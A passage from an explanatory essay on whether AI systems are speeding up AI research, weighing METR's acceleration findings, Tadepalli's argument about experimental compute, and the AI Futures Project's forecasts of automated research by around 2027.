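With this equation, a company would need 3.5 times as much labour to double the pace through labour alone. If it also doubled its research computing power, it would need only twice as much labour. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers had become more productive would have good reason to buy more computers for their experiments, and that allowing for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50 percent. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli is mostly concerned with computing power for experiments.

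If Tadepalli is right, Vinding's bottleneck is already having an effect, and Anthropic has been paying to get round it, as Yudkowsky said people do with bottlenecks. But companies can do this only while they can obtain more chips and afford the electricity, and supplies of both grow more slowly than a company can copy a program.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the acceleration to continue (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). According to its November update, METR's figures imply that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4 percent chance of happening by November. All the forecasters now think that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers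 deliberately slow down. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent.

Some of these forecasts do not depend on further compounding. Lifland and colleagues extended the recent rate of progress in a straight line and still got a date in the second half of 2027. Extending the staff's reports of their productivity gave mid-2028, and a fuller model that lets automation speed up research gave February 2027. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR's report was the largest single influence on the forecasts, and a model that had just failed to predict the evidence could be wrong in other ways too.

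METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The human record alone isn't enough to refute this, because two of the three limits that slowed people hardly apply to AI. But it gives reason to watch the third, the need to run experiments. If experiments limit AI research, progress should slow when a company's computing power stops growing, even if its AI researchers keep getting faster. If progress keeps accelerating on the same computers, then the main limit on AI research was the speed of human thought.
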